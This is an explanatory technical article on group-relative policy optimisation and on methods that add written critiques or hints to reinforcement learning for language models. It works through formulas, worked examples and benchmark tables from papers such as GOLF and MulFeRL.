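# Natural-language critiques in group-relative policy optimisation

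## What is group-relative policy optimisation, and what could a written critique add?

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The model writes several answers to each training prompt, a scoring procedure scores each answer, and an update makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced the algorithm. GRPO has since become the usual choice for training models on problems whose answers a program can check.

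A numerical score gives a model little information about its mistakes. A score of 0 on a page of algebra, for example, doesn't show which line is wrong. Since 2025, several research groups have added written feedback to training, usually a critique of a failed answer, hoping the model will learn from it what it couldn't learn from the score. How much this can help depends on what the algorithm already does without written feedback, and especially on one common situation in which it does nothing.

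### Rewards and advantages

Suppose a model is asked to find cos 2θ, given that θ lies between 0° and 90° and sin θ = 3/5. The identity cos 2θ = 1 − 2 sin²θ gives 1 − 18/25 = 7/25. Current models find this easy, so this example assumes a weaker one that gets it right about a quarter of the time.

The model under training is the policy: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which produces an answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. One complete answer that it writes during training is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. A verifier, here a program that compares the final answer with 7/25, gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. Where no program can check the answer, a second language model can act as judge and assign the reward. (*DeepSeekMath* itself used a trained reward model, a network that scores answers.)

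Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts and two of them end in the correct answer, 7/25. The mean reward is 0.25, and subtracting it from each reward gives the two correct rollouts +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. This difference is the simplest form of the advantage, and its sign determines whether the update makes a rollout more or less likely. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that using the group mean as the baseline is equivalent to comparing each rollout with the average of the other seven and then multiplying by 7/8, a constant that the learning rate absorbs.

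GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict reward. This network is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to estimate the value of every token from a score that is usually given only at the last token. GRPO removes the second network but needs multiple rollouts per question to compute the baseline. The DeepSeek team drew 64 per question.

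Standard GRPO then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k correct answers out of G and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation σ is √(k(G − k))/G. For two correct answers out of eight, σ is 0.433, so the advantage is +1.73 for a correct rollout and −0.58 for a wrong one. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, regardless of what it contributed.

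### The objective

For a question with G rollouts, GRPO maximises the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

The outer sum runs over the rollouts, and the inner sum runs over the tokens in each rollout. $L_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout i, $A_i$ is its advantage, $r_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of its t-th token, and $D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty on that token. The trainer chooses the constants ε and β.

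Sampling rollouts takes a lot of compute, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the batch, and the importance ratio accounts for this difference. It divides a token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Suppose the old policy gave the exponent "²" a probability of 0.20 after "1 − 2 sin" in a correct rollout, and an update has raised this to 0.25. The ratio is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25.

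Clipping limits how far this can go. With ε = 0.2, the ratio is clipped from 1.25 to 1.2, and the minimum selects 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 over 1.25 × 1.73 = 2.17. Because 2.08 doesn't change with the policy's parameters, the token no longer contributes to the gradient. The same happens in a wrong rollout once a token's ratio falls below 0.8. If a token in a correct rollout has become less likely, say with a ratio of 0.7, the minimum selects the unclipped product, so the update can still raise the token's probability. With only one update per batch, as in the DeepSeek experiments, every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. The ratio becomes much more of a problem when critiques are used, because a model with a critique in its prompt samples from a different distribution than the one being trained.

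The KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For each token, let u be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The penalty is u − log u − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the reference gives the exponent token a probability of 0.20 and the policy gives it 0.25, then u = 0.8 and the penalty is about 0.023. The DeepSeek team multiplied the penalty by β = 0.04.

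Many later trainers set β to zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. A learned reward model is accurate only near its training data, so a policy optimised against it must not stray far, whereas a rule-based verifier is equally accurate everywhere. Setting β to zero also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. The argument seems sound for mathematics with a known answer, but it does not carry over to a judge, which is also a learned model and is also less reliable on unfamiliar text.

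### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues also object to both divisions in the objective, the one by rollout length and the one by the standard deviation. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes them. What remains, with β at zero, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),\qquad A_i=R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)$$

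where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout i.

Dividing by length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. If one wrong rollout has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each token of the long one receives a tenth of the penalty, and the policy drifts towards long wrong answers. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. In a comparison on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO's answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers considerably shorter. This mattered because many researchers had read growing length as a sign of growing reasoning ability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a middle course, which is to divide by the total length of the group so that every token in it has equal weight.

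Bay and Yearick prove that with rewards of 0 or 1, and ignoring length, clipping and the KL term, the update from one prompt is a multiplier times a difference: the average direction that would make the correct rollouts more likely, minus the average direction that would make the wrong ones more likely. The multiplier is σ for GRPO and σ² for Dr. GRPO, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt.

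| Correct out of eight | GRPO advantage (right / wrong) | Dr. GRPO advantage (right / wrong) | GRPO multiplier | Dr. GRPO multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues criticise GRPO for giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The table shows this extra weight relative to Dr. GRPO. When the number of correct answers falls from four to one, GRPO's update shrinks to 66% of its size, while Dr. GRPO's shrinks to 44%. Both methods still make their largest update when right and wrong answers are evenly split. The extra weight may not be a fault, despite the word "bias". In a simulation with 6,000 artificial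 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

### When every answer is wrong

The top row of the table matters most for critiques. Suppose all eight rollouts leave the sine unsquared and end in −1/5. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. (Dividing by σ would give 0/0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) The policy learns nothing from the eight rollouts, despite the computation used to produce them. If the trainer has kept the KL penalty, the prompt's only effect is to pull the policy back towards the reference model. Dr. GRPO has the same problem because it also subtracts the mean from each reward.

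A group produces no update when its answers are all correct or all wrong. The missing update matters more when they are all wrong, because the policy has yet to learn to solve that problem, whereas it has little left to learn from one it already answers correctly.

If each rollout is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a group is all right with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that it contains both right and wrong answers is therefore

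1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the probability of a mixed group peaks at p = 1/2 and is roughly G × p when p is small. For the imagined model with p = 0.25, a group of eight is mixed 90% of the time. At p = 0.02, about 85% of groups are all wrong (0.98⁸), and only 15% produce any update. Sampling 64 rollouts, as the DeepSeek team did, reduces the all-wrong share at p = 0.02 to 27% but takes eight times the computation, and no group size helps when p = 0.

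On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong. That figure combines harmless groups with harmful ones, and it would change with a stronger or weaker policy. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measures the harm more directly by counting the steps in a training run in which each prompt yielded any update. Hard prompts averaged 2.14 such steps per run and easy ones 5.26. The hard prompts yielded fewer updates because they rarely produced mixed groups. Normalisation did not hold them back, since dividing by the standard deviation scaled up their advantages in mixed groups by about 17% more than those of easy prompts. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, calls the problems that a policy almost never solves the "dead zone", and reports that plain GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard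 mathematics set even with sixteen attempts at each problem.

A common remedy, used in a GRPO variant called DAPO, is to discard uniform groups and sample other prompts in their place. This saves computation, but it cannot produce a correct answer to a problem the policy always gets wrong. That requires changing something about the policy's input.

### What the words could add

Here is one failed attempt at the example problem, with the kinds of help that the literature distinguishes.

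| Text | Wording for this problem |
|---|---|
| Attempt | The double-angle identity gives cos 2θ = 1 − 2 sin θ. Since sin θ = 3/5, cos 2θ = 1 − 6/5 = −1/5. |
| Indicative critique | The solution is incorrect. |
| Indicative critique with the answer | The solution is incorrect; the correct answer is 7/25. |
| Step-by-step critique | A double-angle identity is the right tool, but the sine in it must be squared. The version used here fails at θ = 30°, where it gives 0 instead of 1/2. The arithmetic after that line is consistent. Conclusion: incorrect. |
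| Hint | Before you rely on an identity, test it on an angle whose cosine you know. |

A critique is feedback on a completed attempt. A refinement is the new answer the policy writes given the attempt and its critique. A hint is text added to the prompt before a fresh attempt. Critiques and hints differ more in where they are placed than in what they contain. For example, in the method of Xia and colleagues, the model that writes hints reads a failed rollout, but the policy then starts over without seeing that rollout.

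The scalar reward for the attempt is 0. In a group with two correct answers, every token in the attempt gets the same advantage of −0.58, including the tokens that introduced a double-angle identity, which was the right idea. If the correct rollouts also used that identity, their positive advantages push its probability back up. Over many groups with both right and wrong answers, the updates concentrate where the two diverge, so the reward does locate errors, but only slowly and statistically. This can't happen in an all-wrong group, which has no correct answer to compare with. A reward of 0 also carries almost no information on a problem with p = 0.02. By Shannon's measure, a verdict on such a problem carries about 0.14 bits on average, compared with 1 bit at p = 0.5.

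*DeepSeekMath* also tried a more detailed form of numerical feedback, process supervision, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. A good step score would mark the first line of the attempt as wrong, but it would not show that the sine needs squaring. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for critiques in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* because numerical feedback cannot convey why an answer failed or how to correct it.

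The indicative critique has the same gap, because "The solution is incorrect" only repeats the reward in words. Any benefit must come from prompting the policy to try again with its first attempt in view. Adding the answer creates a different problem, since a policy that has read "7/25" can end any argument with 7/25, sound or not, and the verifier will give it a 1. Hints raise the same concern to varying degrees. Xia and colleagues contrast "try factoring the left-hand side", a strategy the model might have found by itself, with a hint that supplies the critical step by stating that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3).

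Researchers have used such text in four ways. The policy can read a critique and write a refinement, which then joins the training data. It can attempt the problem again with a hint in the prompt. It can learn to predict the critique a teacher would write about its answer. Finally, the trainer can use the feedback to re-score the tokens of the original rollout. The same model, now with the feedback in its context, assigns each token a new probability, and the update follows the differences. In the example, the critique would make "θ" directly after "sin" much less likely but hardly change the probability of "1 − 2", so the update would mainly target the missing exponent. In all four cases, the deployed model will have neither critique nor hint in its context, so the gain has to persist without them.

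### Written feedback before reinforcement learning

Predicting the critique is the oldest of these ideas. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (2016) introduced forward prediction, in which a small dialogue model answers a question, a teacher replies in ordinary language, and the model learns by predicting the reply. The method got promising results even without a reward signal. Later that year, *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) applied it online, updating the model as feedback came in. When one type of reply, such as praise or correction, dominated the feedback, the model could end up predicting the same output for every input. The remedy was to cluster the teacher's replies and train evenly across the clusters.

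With large language models, researchers turned to refinements. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) argues that a comparison between two outputs conveys little about what people want. Instead, a model summarises a Reddit post, a person writes feedback on the summary, and a model uses the feedback to write five refinements. A language model picks the refinement that best incorporates the feedback, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning then teaches the original model to produce it from the post alone. As in the later methods, the trained model never sees the feedback behind the better summary. Correcting exactly for this mismatch would require probabilities the researchers could not compute, so they assumed the correction was constant.

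In their side experiments, the ability to use feedback at all depended heavily on model size. Given written instructions to remove particular words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced the exact target 38.5% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.2% of the time. Much smaller models now do this routinely. Human evaluators also preferred the refinement chosen by the language model to a random one in 56% of comparisons, but they preferred the longest refinement to a random one in 65%, so the language model did poorly as a grader.

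In January 2025, the leading work on critiques still used supervised training. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques of flawed answers rather than to imitate correct answers. Scores on six mathematics benchmarks were 4–10% higher than with imitation, and the result matched a reinforcement learning run that used 140 times as much computation.

Apart from the 2016 dialogue experiments, all of this work relied largely on text collected in advance. *DeepSeekMath* suggests why that is a handicap. It compares fine-tuning a small model on correct answers sampled from the initial model with fine-tuning it on correct answers sampled from the current one. The two did equally well early on, but fresh samples gave a clear lead later, as the current model moved away from the initial one. The experiment involved no critiques, but the same reasoning applies to them,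 since a critique of a mistake the policy no longer makes is of little use to it. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that fixed collections of critiques and refinements cannot adapt as the policy changes. In their method, Critique-GRPO, critiques of the policy's latest failures are written during training.

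## Why pool the critiques of a whole group?

Critique-GRPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives the policy one failed attempt at a time, with a critique of it, and has it try again. The other attempts in the group could also be useful. If eight rollouts fail in three different ways, one of them may contain a step that another lacks. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces GOLF, short for group-level language feedback. GOLF puts all the failed attempts at a problem and their critiques into one prompt, and the policy uses them to write its refinements.

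### How GOLF works

For each problem, the policy writes a group of N rollouts (eight in the experiments), and each rollout gets a reward of 0 or 1 and a critique. GOLF appends every rollout that scored 0, with its critique, to the problem. The same policy then samples N refinements from this pooled prompt, and these also get rewards.

If the mean reward of the original group is below 1/N, GOLF replaces a random failed rollout with one randomly chosen successful refinement. Huang and colleagues call this rule adaptive injection. When rewards are 0 or 1, the mean is a multiple of 1/N, so a mean below 1/N must be zero and the rule applies only to groups in which every rollout failed.

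The policy then trains on the repaired group as a set of answers to the plain problem. With the KL penalty at zero, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\Big[\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)+\sum_{t}f(r_{*,t})\,A_*\Big]$$

The first sum covers the policy's own rollouts, the second covers the injected refinement (marked with an asterisk), and Z is the number of tokens in the whole group. GOLF computes advantages as Dr. GRPO does. For the injected refinement, the importance ratio is each token's probability given the plain problem divided by its probability given the pooled prompt. GOLF passes this ratio through a policy-shaping function, f(u) = u/(u + 0.1), instead of clipping it, which gives unlikely tokens more influence.

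The policy also trains on the refinements, with the pooled prompt in its context. They are treated as a separate group with their own advantages. This training is meant to make the policy better at refining, so that later refinements supply correct answers to more groups that had none.

### A group of eight

In the earlier problem, the policy must find cos 2θ given that sin θ = 3/5. Suppose it produces eight rollouts and all of them score 0. Five don't square the sine and get −1/5. Two take cos 2θ to be 2 cos θ and get 8/5. The last one uses the right identity but makes a subtraction error and gets 8/25.

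In the maths experiments, every failed attempt at a problem gets the same critique, which marks the answer as incorrect and gives the correct one, here 7/25. The prompt instructs the policy to keep valid steps and repair the others, and warns "Do NOT work backwards from the ground truth". A policy that compares the attempts could take the identity from the eighth attempt and redo the subtraction.

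| Group | Text in the prompt | Correct | Mean reward | Advantage (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Problem | 0 of 8 | 0 | none / 0 |
| Original, after injection | Problem | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| Refinements | Problem, attempts, critiques | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | +0.625 / −0.375 |

The policy trains on the injected refinement twice, once as an answer to the problem alone and once as an answer to the pooled prompt. If all eight refinements had also failed, the policy would have learned nothing from either group. If one of the original rollouts had been right, the group's mean reward would have been exactly 1/8 and GOLF would have injected nothing, although the refinements would still have trained the policy to refine answers.

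For maths, pooling the critiques adds no information because all eight are the same sentence, so only the other attempts are new. Critiques vary more on other tasks. For instruction following, the critique is a sentence giving the checking program's result, such as how many different words the answer contains and how many it needs. For code, the feedback consists of runtime errors and failed tests.

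### Results without a verifier

No program can check answers in open-ended chat, so the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 acts as a judge and compares each rollout with a reference answer by GPT-4o. The reward is 1 if the judge prefers the rollout. The same model writes the critique, under instructions not to mention or paraphrase the reference. Huang and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 chat prompts and used GPT-4o to grade the results on five benchmarks. One of these, AlpacaEval, gives both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

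| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, all six scores | Llama-3.1-8B, without length-controlled score | Qwen3-8B, all six scores | Qwen3-8B, without length-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, same reward | 39.94 | 39.29 | 66.97 | 66.70 |
| Critique-GRPO | 40.92 | 40.44 | 66.96 | 66.38 |
| GOLF | 50.19 | 46.30 | 69.26 | 68.73 |

GOLF's length-controlled score on Llama looks wrong, at 69.67% against a raw win rate of 53.42%. Length control lowers the score of every other Llama model in the comparison, and on Qwen3-8B it never adds more than 3.6 points. Huang and colleagues also discuss the training curves, where they put GOLF's final lead over GRPO on this score at 12.7%. That would make GOLF's score about 48.7, and the axis of that curve stops at 50. The other percentages in the same passage don't match the results table either, so this doesn't prove an error, but it seems safer to leave the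 score out. Without it, GOLF's lead over Critique-GRPO on Llama falls from 9.3 points to 5.9, and the 22.7% improvement claimed in the paper's introduction becomes 14.5%.

Most of the remaining lead comes from WildBench (34.4 against 25.1) and the second version of Arena-Hard (25.0 against 13.7). The lead is much smaller on Qwen3-8B, at a little over two points, and Critique-GRPO does no better there than GRPO without critiques.

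The claimed 2.2-fold gain in sample efficiency is measured in training steps. On Llama, GOLF took 80 steps to match GRPO's final length-controlled score, and GRPO needed 2.25 times as many. The corresponding factors were 2.3 on WildBench and 2.1 on Arena-Hard. But GOLF samples 16 answers per prompt at each step and GRPO samples eight, so the gain is only about 1.1-fold when measured in sampled answers.

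A control run is better evidence for GOLF. Huang and colleagues ran GRPO on Llama with 16 rollouts per prompt, the same total as GOLF. Excluding the doubtful score, GRPO averages 37.7 over the other four with eight rollouts and 39.7 with 16, while GOLF averages 44.5. Extra sampling therefore explains about two points of GOLF's roughly seven-point lead over GRPO with eight rollouts.

### Results with a verifier

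On maths and instruction following, GOLF beat GRPO on every benchmark for both sizes of Qwen3.

| Benchmark | 4B, GRPO | 4B, GOLF | 8B, GRPO | 8B, GOLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 42.72 | 49.18 | 55.05 | 58.49 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 35.42 | 38.10 | 38.02 | 41.65 |
| AMC 2023 (maths) | 76.85 | 77.15 | 78.61 | 80.74 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 33.33 | 37.67 | 35.65 | 38.33 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 84.45 | 86.51 | 84.76 | 87.80 |

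The gains are consistent but modest. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the larger model's 3.4-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to about one more problem solved. (The paper's text gives this gain as 4.44 points, but its table gives 3.44.) Critique-GRPO, which Huang and colleagues reran on the same data, mostly scored between the two methods.

GOLF also stayed ahead of GRPO on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 when a problem counted as solved if any of up to 128 attempts was right. Its lead grew with the number of attempts. This suggests that the policy learned to solve new problems, not just to solve familiar ones more reliably.

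On competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, GOLF reached 47.7% and GRPO 44.1%. This is a narrower test, because training and evaluation used the same problems, with half of the hidden tests held back for evaluation. SDPO, which uses feedback to re-score the tokens of the original rollout, reached 47.5%, so pooling had no clear advantage over it.

### Which parts of GOLF matter

Before training with GOLF, Huang and colleagues tested the idea on 500 maths problems that Qwen3-8B had failed on all four attempts. The model wrote four refinements per problem, with different kinds of help.

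| Help with the failed attempt | Problems solved at least once | Correct refinements |
|---|---|---|
| Told only that it is wrong | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Other failed attempts | 18.8% | 6.65% |
| Critique by a larger model | 27.6% | 17.0% |
| Critique and other attempts | 30.4% | 17.55% |

With the other attempts added to the critique, the model solved 14 more of the 500 problems but produced only 11 more correct refinements out of 2,000. So most of the benefit came from the critique itself, and pooling led to at least one correct answer on a few more problems. The zeros in the first row are hard to believe, because even without useful help, 2,000 new tries should produce a few correct answers by chance, unless the model mostly repeated its earlier answers.

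The training runs on Llama point the same way. Without the doubtful score, full GOLF averages 41.9 over the three remaining benchmarks, compared with 39.6 without the other attempts and 35.8 without the critiques. But on WildBench, GOLF did better without the other attempts. And if full GOLF's true length-controlled score is near 48.7, both reduced versions beat it on that measure, with 52.7 and 51.0.

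On maths with Qwen3-8B, GOLF averages 60.3 and GRPO averages 57.2. GOLF's average falls to 58.5 without the other attempts and 58.1 without the critiques. These are relative drops of 3.0% and 3.6%, although the paper's text gives 6.6% and 4.9%. Removing the critiques here hides the correct answer from the policy, so about two thirds of GOLF's lead over GRPO depends on showing the policy that answer.

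The timing of injection matters more than pooling does. When Huang and colleagues injected the best refinement into every group on Llama, the average of the four scores fell from 44.5 to 34.8, below the 37.7 of GRPO without feedback. They suggest that constant injection dilutes the benefit. One possible reason is that the policy gets less credit for its own correct rollouts, even in groups that already provide a learning signal. In a group with four correct rollouts out of eight, each correct one has an advantage of +0.5. Replacing a failure with a correct refinement raises the mean to 0.625 and reduces that advantage to +0.375.

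They also tried teaching the refinements by supervised imitation instead of injecting them into the group. This matched GOLF on WildBench but averaged only 35.4 over the four scores. Creative writing fell the most, to 44.4, compared with 54.0 for the untrained model. A likely reason is that imitation only raises the probability of the chosen text, whereas the update on a repaired group also lowers the probability of its seven failures.

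Huang and colleagues measured refining skill with RefineBench, where an answer passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. When the models could see the checklist, untrained Llama passed 31.8% of the time, the GRPO model 42.8% and the GOLF model 57.1%. Without the checklist, the figures were 13.8%, 24.3% and 28.4%. Training with GRPO, but not with GOLF, made the model slightly worse at refining answers about law. The test sets look small, since most of the biology scores are multiples of 1/22. Huang and colleagues report no run of GOLF without the refinement objective, so it is unclear whether refining skill also improves the policy's first answers.

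Joint training doesn't require pooling. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), each attempt gets its own critique and one new answer. The original and new answers then form one group, and the new answers also train the policy as a separate group with the feedback in context. In the example above, three successes among 16 answers would give a mean of 0.1875 and an advantage of +0.8125 for each success before any normalisation. This design adds new answers for every prompt, whereas GOLF adds one only when all the rollouts fail.

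### MulFeRL: several rounds of feedback

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also pools critiques across a group. It came out in January, two months before GOLF. It collects feedback only when all eight rollouts in the first group fail. If only some fail, the policy trains on the group with ordinary GRPO, and if all eight are right, the trainer skips the problem.

When every attempt in a group is wrong, GPT-4o reads the attempts two at a time, writes four critiques and merges them into one. The merged critique identifies the main mistake and lists steps to fix it, but GPT-4o is instructed not to reveal the answer. In the cos 2θ example, the critique might point out that the identity needs a squared sine. The policy then tries the problem eight more times, with the merged critique in a fixed slot at the start of its reasoning. Its input doesn't include the failed attempts, so the critique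 works much like a hint.

What happens next depends on the new group:

- If some of the new answers are right, the policy trains on them with GRPO, with the feedback still in the prompt. Three successes out of eight would have an advantage of +1.29 each, and the five failures −0.77.
- If all eight are right, their advantages are all zero, so MulFeRL compares them with the eight failures from the previous round.
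- If all eight are wrong, GPT-4o writes new feedback. After two rounds without success, the trainer gives up on the problem for that step.

The comparison in the second case uses a separate loss, feedback-contrastive optimisation (FCO). It pairs each success y⁺ with a randomly chosen failure y⁻ and minimises

$$-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\tau\,[\,s(y^+)-s(y^-)-\gamma\,]\big)$$

Here s is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over an answer's tokens, γ is an optional margin, and τ controls the strength. Each answer keeps the prompt that produced it, so the success has feedback in its context and, after the first round, the failure does not.

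Unlike GOLF's injection, neither loss directly trains the policy to give the successful answer to the plain problem, so the improvement has to carry over from prompts with feedback to prompts without it. The output format may help because it has the policy begin its reasoning with a short note on pitfalls and a plan when no outside feedback is available. But the format alone isn't enough, since GRPO models trained to use it did worse than ordinary GRPO models.

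Li and colleagues trained two models on 4,000 maths problems and tested them without outside feedback on five maths benchmarks and three science and general-reasoning benchmarks. The table gives the average over all eight.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.58 | 61.24 |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.83 | 63.65 |
| Imitating GPT-4o, at the same API cost | 44.11 | 66.22 |
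| MulFeRL, feedback from Qwen3-1.7B | 43.35 | 61.32 |
| MulFeRL, feedback from the untrained policy | not reported | 65.62 |
| MulFeRL, feedback from GPT-4o | 46.26 | 68.36 |

MulFeRL with GPT-4o's feedback scored highest on both models, with a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points over five runs. But imitating GPT-4o's outputs achieved about two thirds of MulFeRL's gain over GRPO, so much of the benefit may come from access to a stronger model. The result with self-written feedback is better evidence for the method, because it beat GRPO by more than four points without a stronger model. Feedback from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B barely improved Qwen3-4B.

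MulFeRL also generates up to 24 rollouts for a problem the model keeps failing, three times as many as GRPO. Li and colleagues report no GRPO run with the same number of rollouts. Additional rounds brought diminishing returns, and the time per training step kept rising.

Removing FCO lowered the score by 3.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.4 on Qwen3-4B. With the listed τ of 0.005 and loss weight of 0.01, FCO's coefficient on the update is more than ten thousand times smaller than that of a typical mixed group under GRPO. It's hard to see how such a weak term could have that effect unless the listed values are misprints or the code rescales the loss.

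Li and colleagues also trained a verdict-only version of MulFeRL, which was told only that its answers were wrong. They then tested this version, full MulFeRL and GRPO by giving each model one retry after the same kind of feedback. On Qwen3-4B, full MulFeRL scored 69.1, the verdict-only version 64.4 and GRPO 62.7. On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 47.3, 43.1 and 41.4. Since all the models got the same kind of help at test time, nearly three quarters of MulFeRL's gain over GRPO in this comparison came from the content of the critiques during training.

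## How can a model learn from an answer written with help it will not have later?

GOLF and MulFeRL get correct answers to hard problems by adding text to the prompt, but users of the finished model won't supply that text. An answer is an off-context sample if the policy wrote it with a critique or hint in the prompt and then trains on it as an answer to the problem alone. Such an answer may depend on the missing text.

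*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. The policy has to find the largest possible sum of cubes of 1,970 positive integers that add up to 2,007. It correctly sets one integer to 38 and the rest to 1, but then adds 54,872 and 1,969 incorrectly. The critique points out the error and gives the right sum, 56,841. In the refinement, the policy first gets 56,861, writes that it must be precise, and then gives 56,841 without any new working. The correction is easy with the critique in view, but training on it as an answer to the plain problem teaches the policy to replace one number with another that it had no way of knowing.

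### Better second answers, similar first answers

After deployment, the model will answer without critiques, so training should raise the expected reward of its first answer. Song and colleagues call the task of doing this with training-time critiques "RL from Text Feedback" (RLTF). In their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers a problem, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes a critique, and Llama answers again. The obvious approach is to train on the whole exchange with ordinary multi-turn GRPO, but that maximises the expected sum of the rewards for both answers.

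The table compares GRPO trained on single answers with GRPO trained on both answers. Scores are percentages correct.

| Task | One-answer training | Two-answer training, first answer | Two-answer training, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Shortest Path (through a grid) | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.6 |
| Binary Matrix (distance to the nearest zero) | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
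| MATH500 (competition problems) | 52.6 | 52.3 | 69.2 |

On three of the four tasks, the critiques made the second answer much better but left the first only as good as it would have been under one-answer training. This is because the second reward directly changes the probability of the second answer given the problem, the first attempt and the critique, but not its probability given the problem alone. Both probabilities come from the same network, so some skill can carry over. On Binary Matrix, the fourth task, nearly all of it did, and Song and colleagues don't explain why.

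The objective may also have limited improvement in the first answers. Training ended an exchange as soon as an answer was right. If the missing second reward counts as 0, the total is 1 whether the policy is right at once or only after a critique, so a correct first answer earns no extra reward.

Training a policy on prompts that include guidance can make it worse at answering without that guidance. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) show this in *Off-Context GRPO* with a toy policy that chooses between two methods. One is a shortcut that always works with guidance and never without it. The other is a sound method that works, say, 30% of the time either way. A policy that picks each method half the time succeeds on 65% of guided attempts and 15% of plain ones. If training on guided prompts teaches it to always take the shortcut, the guided rate rises to 100% and the plain rate falls to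 0.

### Weighting a refinement by its plain-prompt probability

Importance weighting offers a correction that is exact in theory. Let P(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to the plain problem, and Q(y) its probability when the attempt and critique are also in the prompt. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward under P. Multiplying and dividing by Q gives

$$J=\sum_y P(y)\,R(y)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,R(y)$$

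The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from Q, which are the refinements. Each reward is multiplied by the weight W = P/Q. Since the gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P, it follows that

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[\,W(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log P(y)\,\big]$$

With this weighting, refinements give an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the plain problem, as long as every correct answer the policy could give without the critique is also possible with it.

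Suppose the policy solves the cos 2θ problem 2% of the time without a critique and 50% of the time with one. The average weight is 0.02/0.50 = 0.04 for correct refinements and 0.98/0.50 = 1.96 for wrong ones. The weighted success rate is 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02, which correctly matches the success rate without the critique.

In the best case this is very efficient. If every correct refinement had a weight of exactly 0.04, half the samples would be correct instead of one in fifty, and one refinement would estimate the plain success rate with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.14 for one ordinary rollout.

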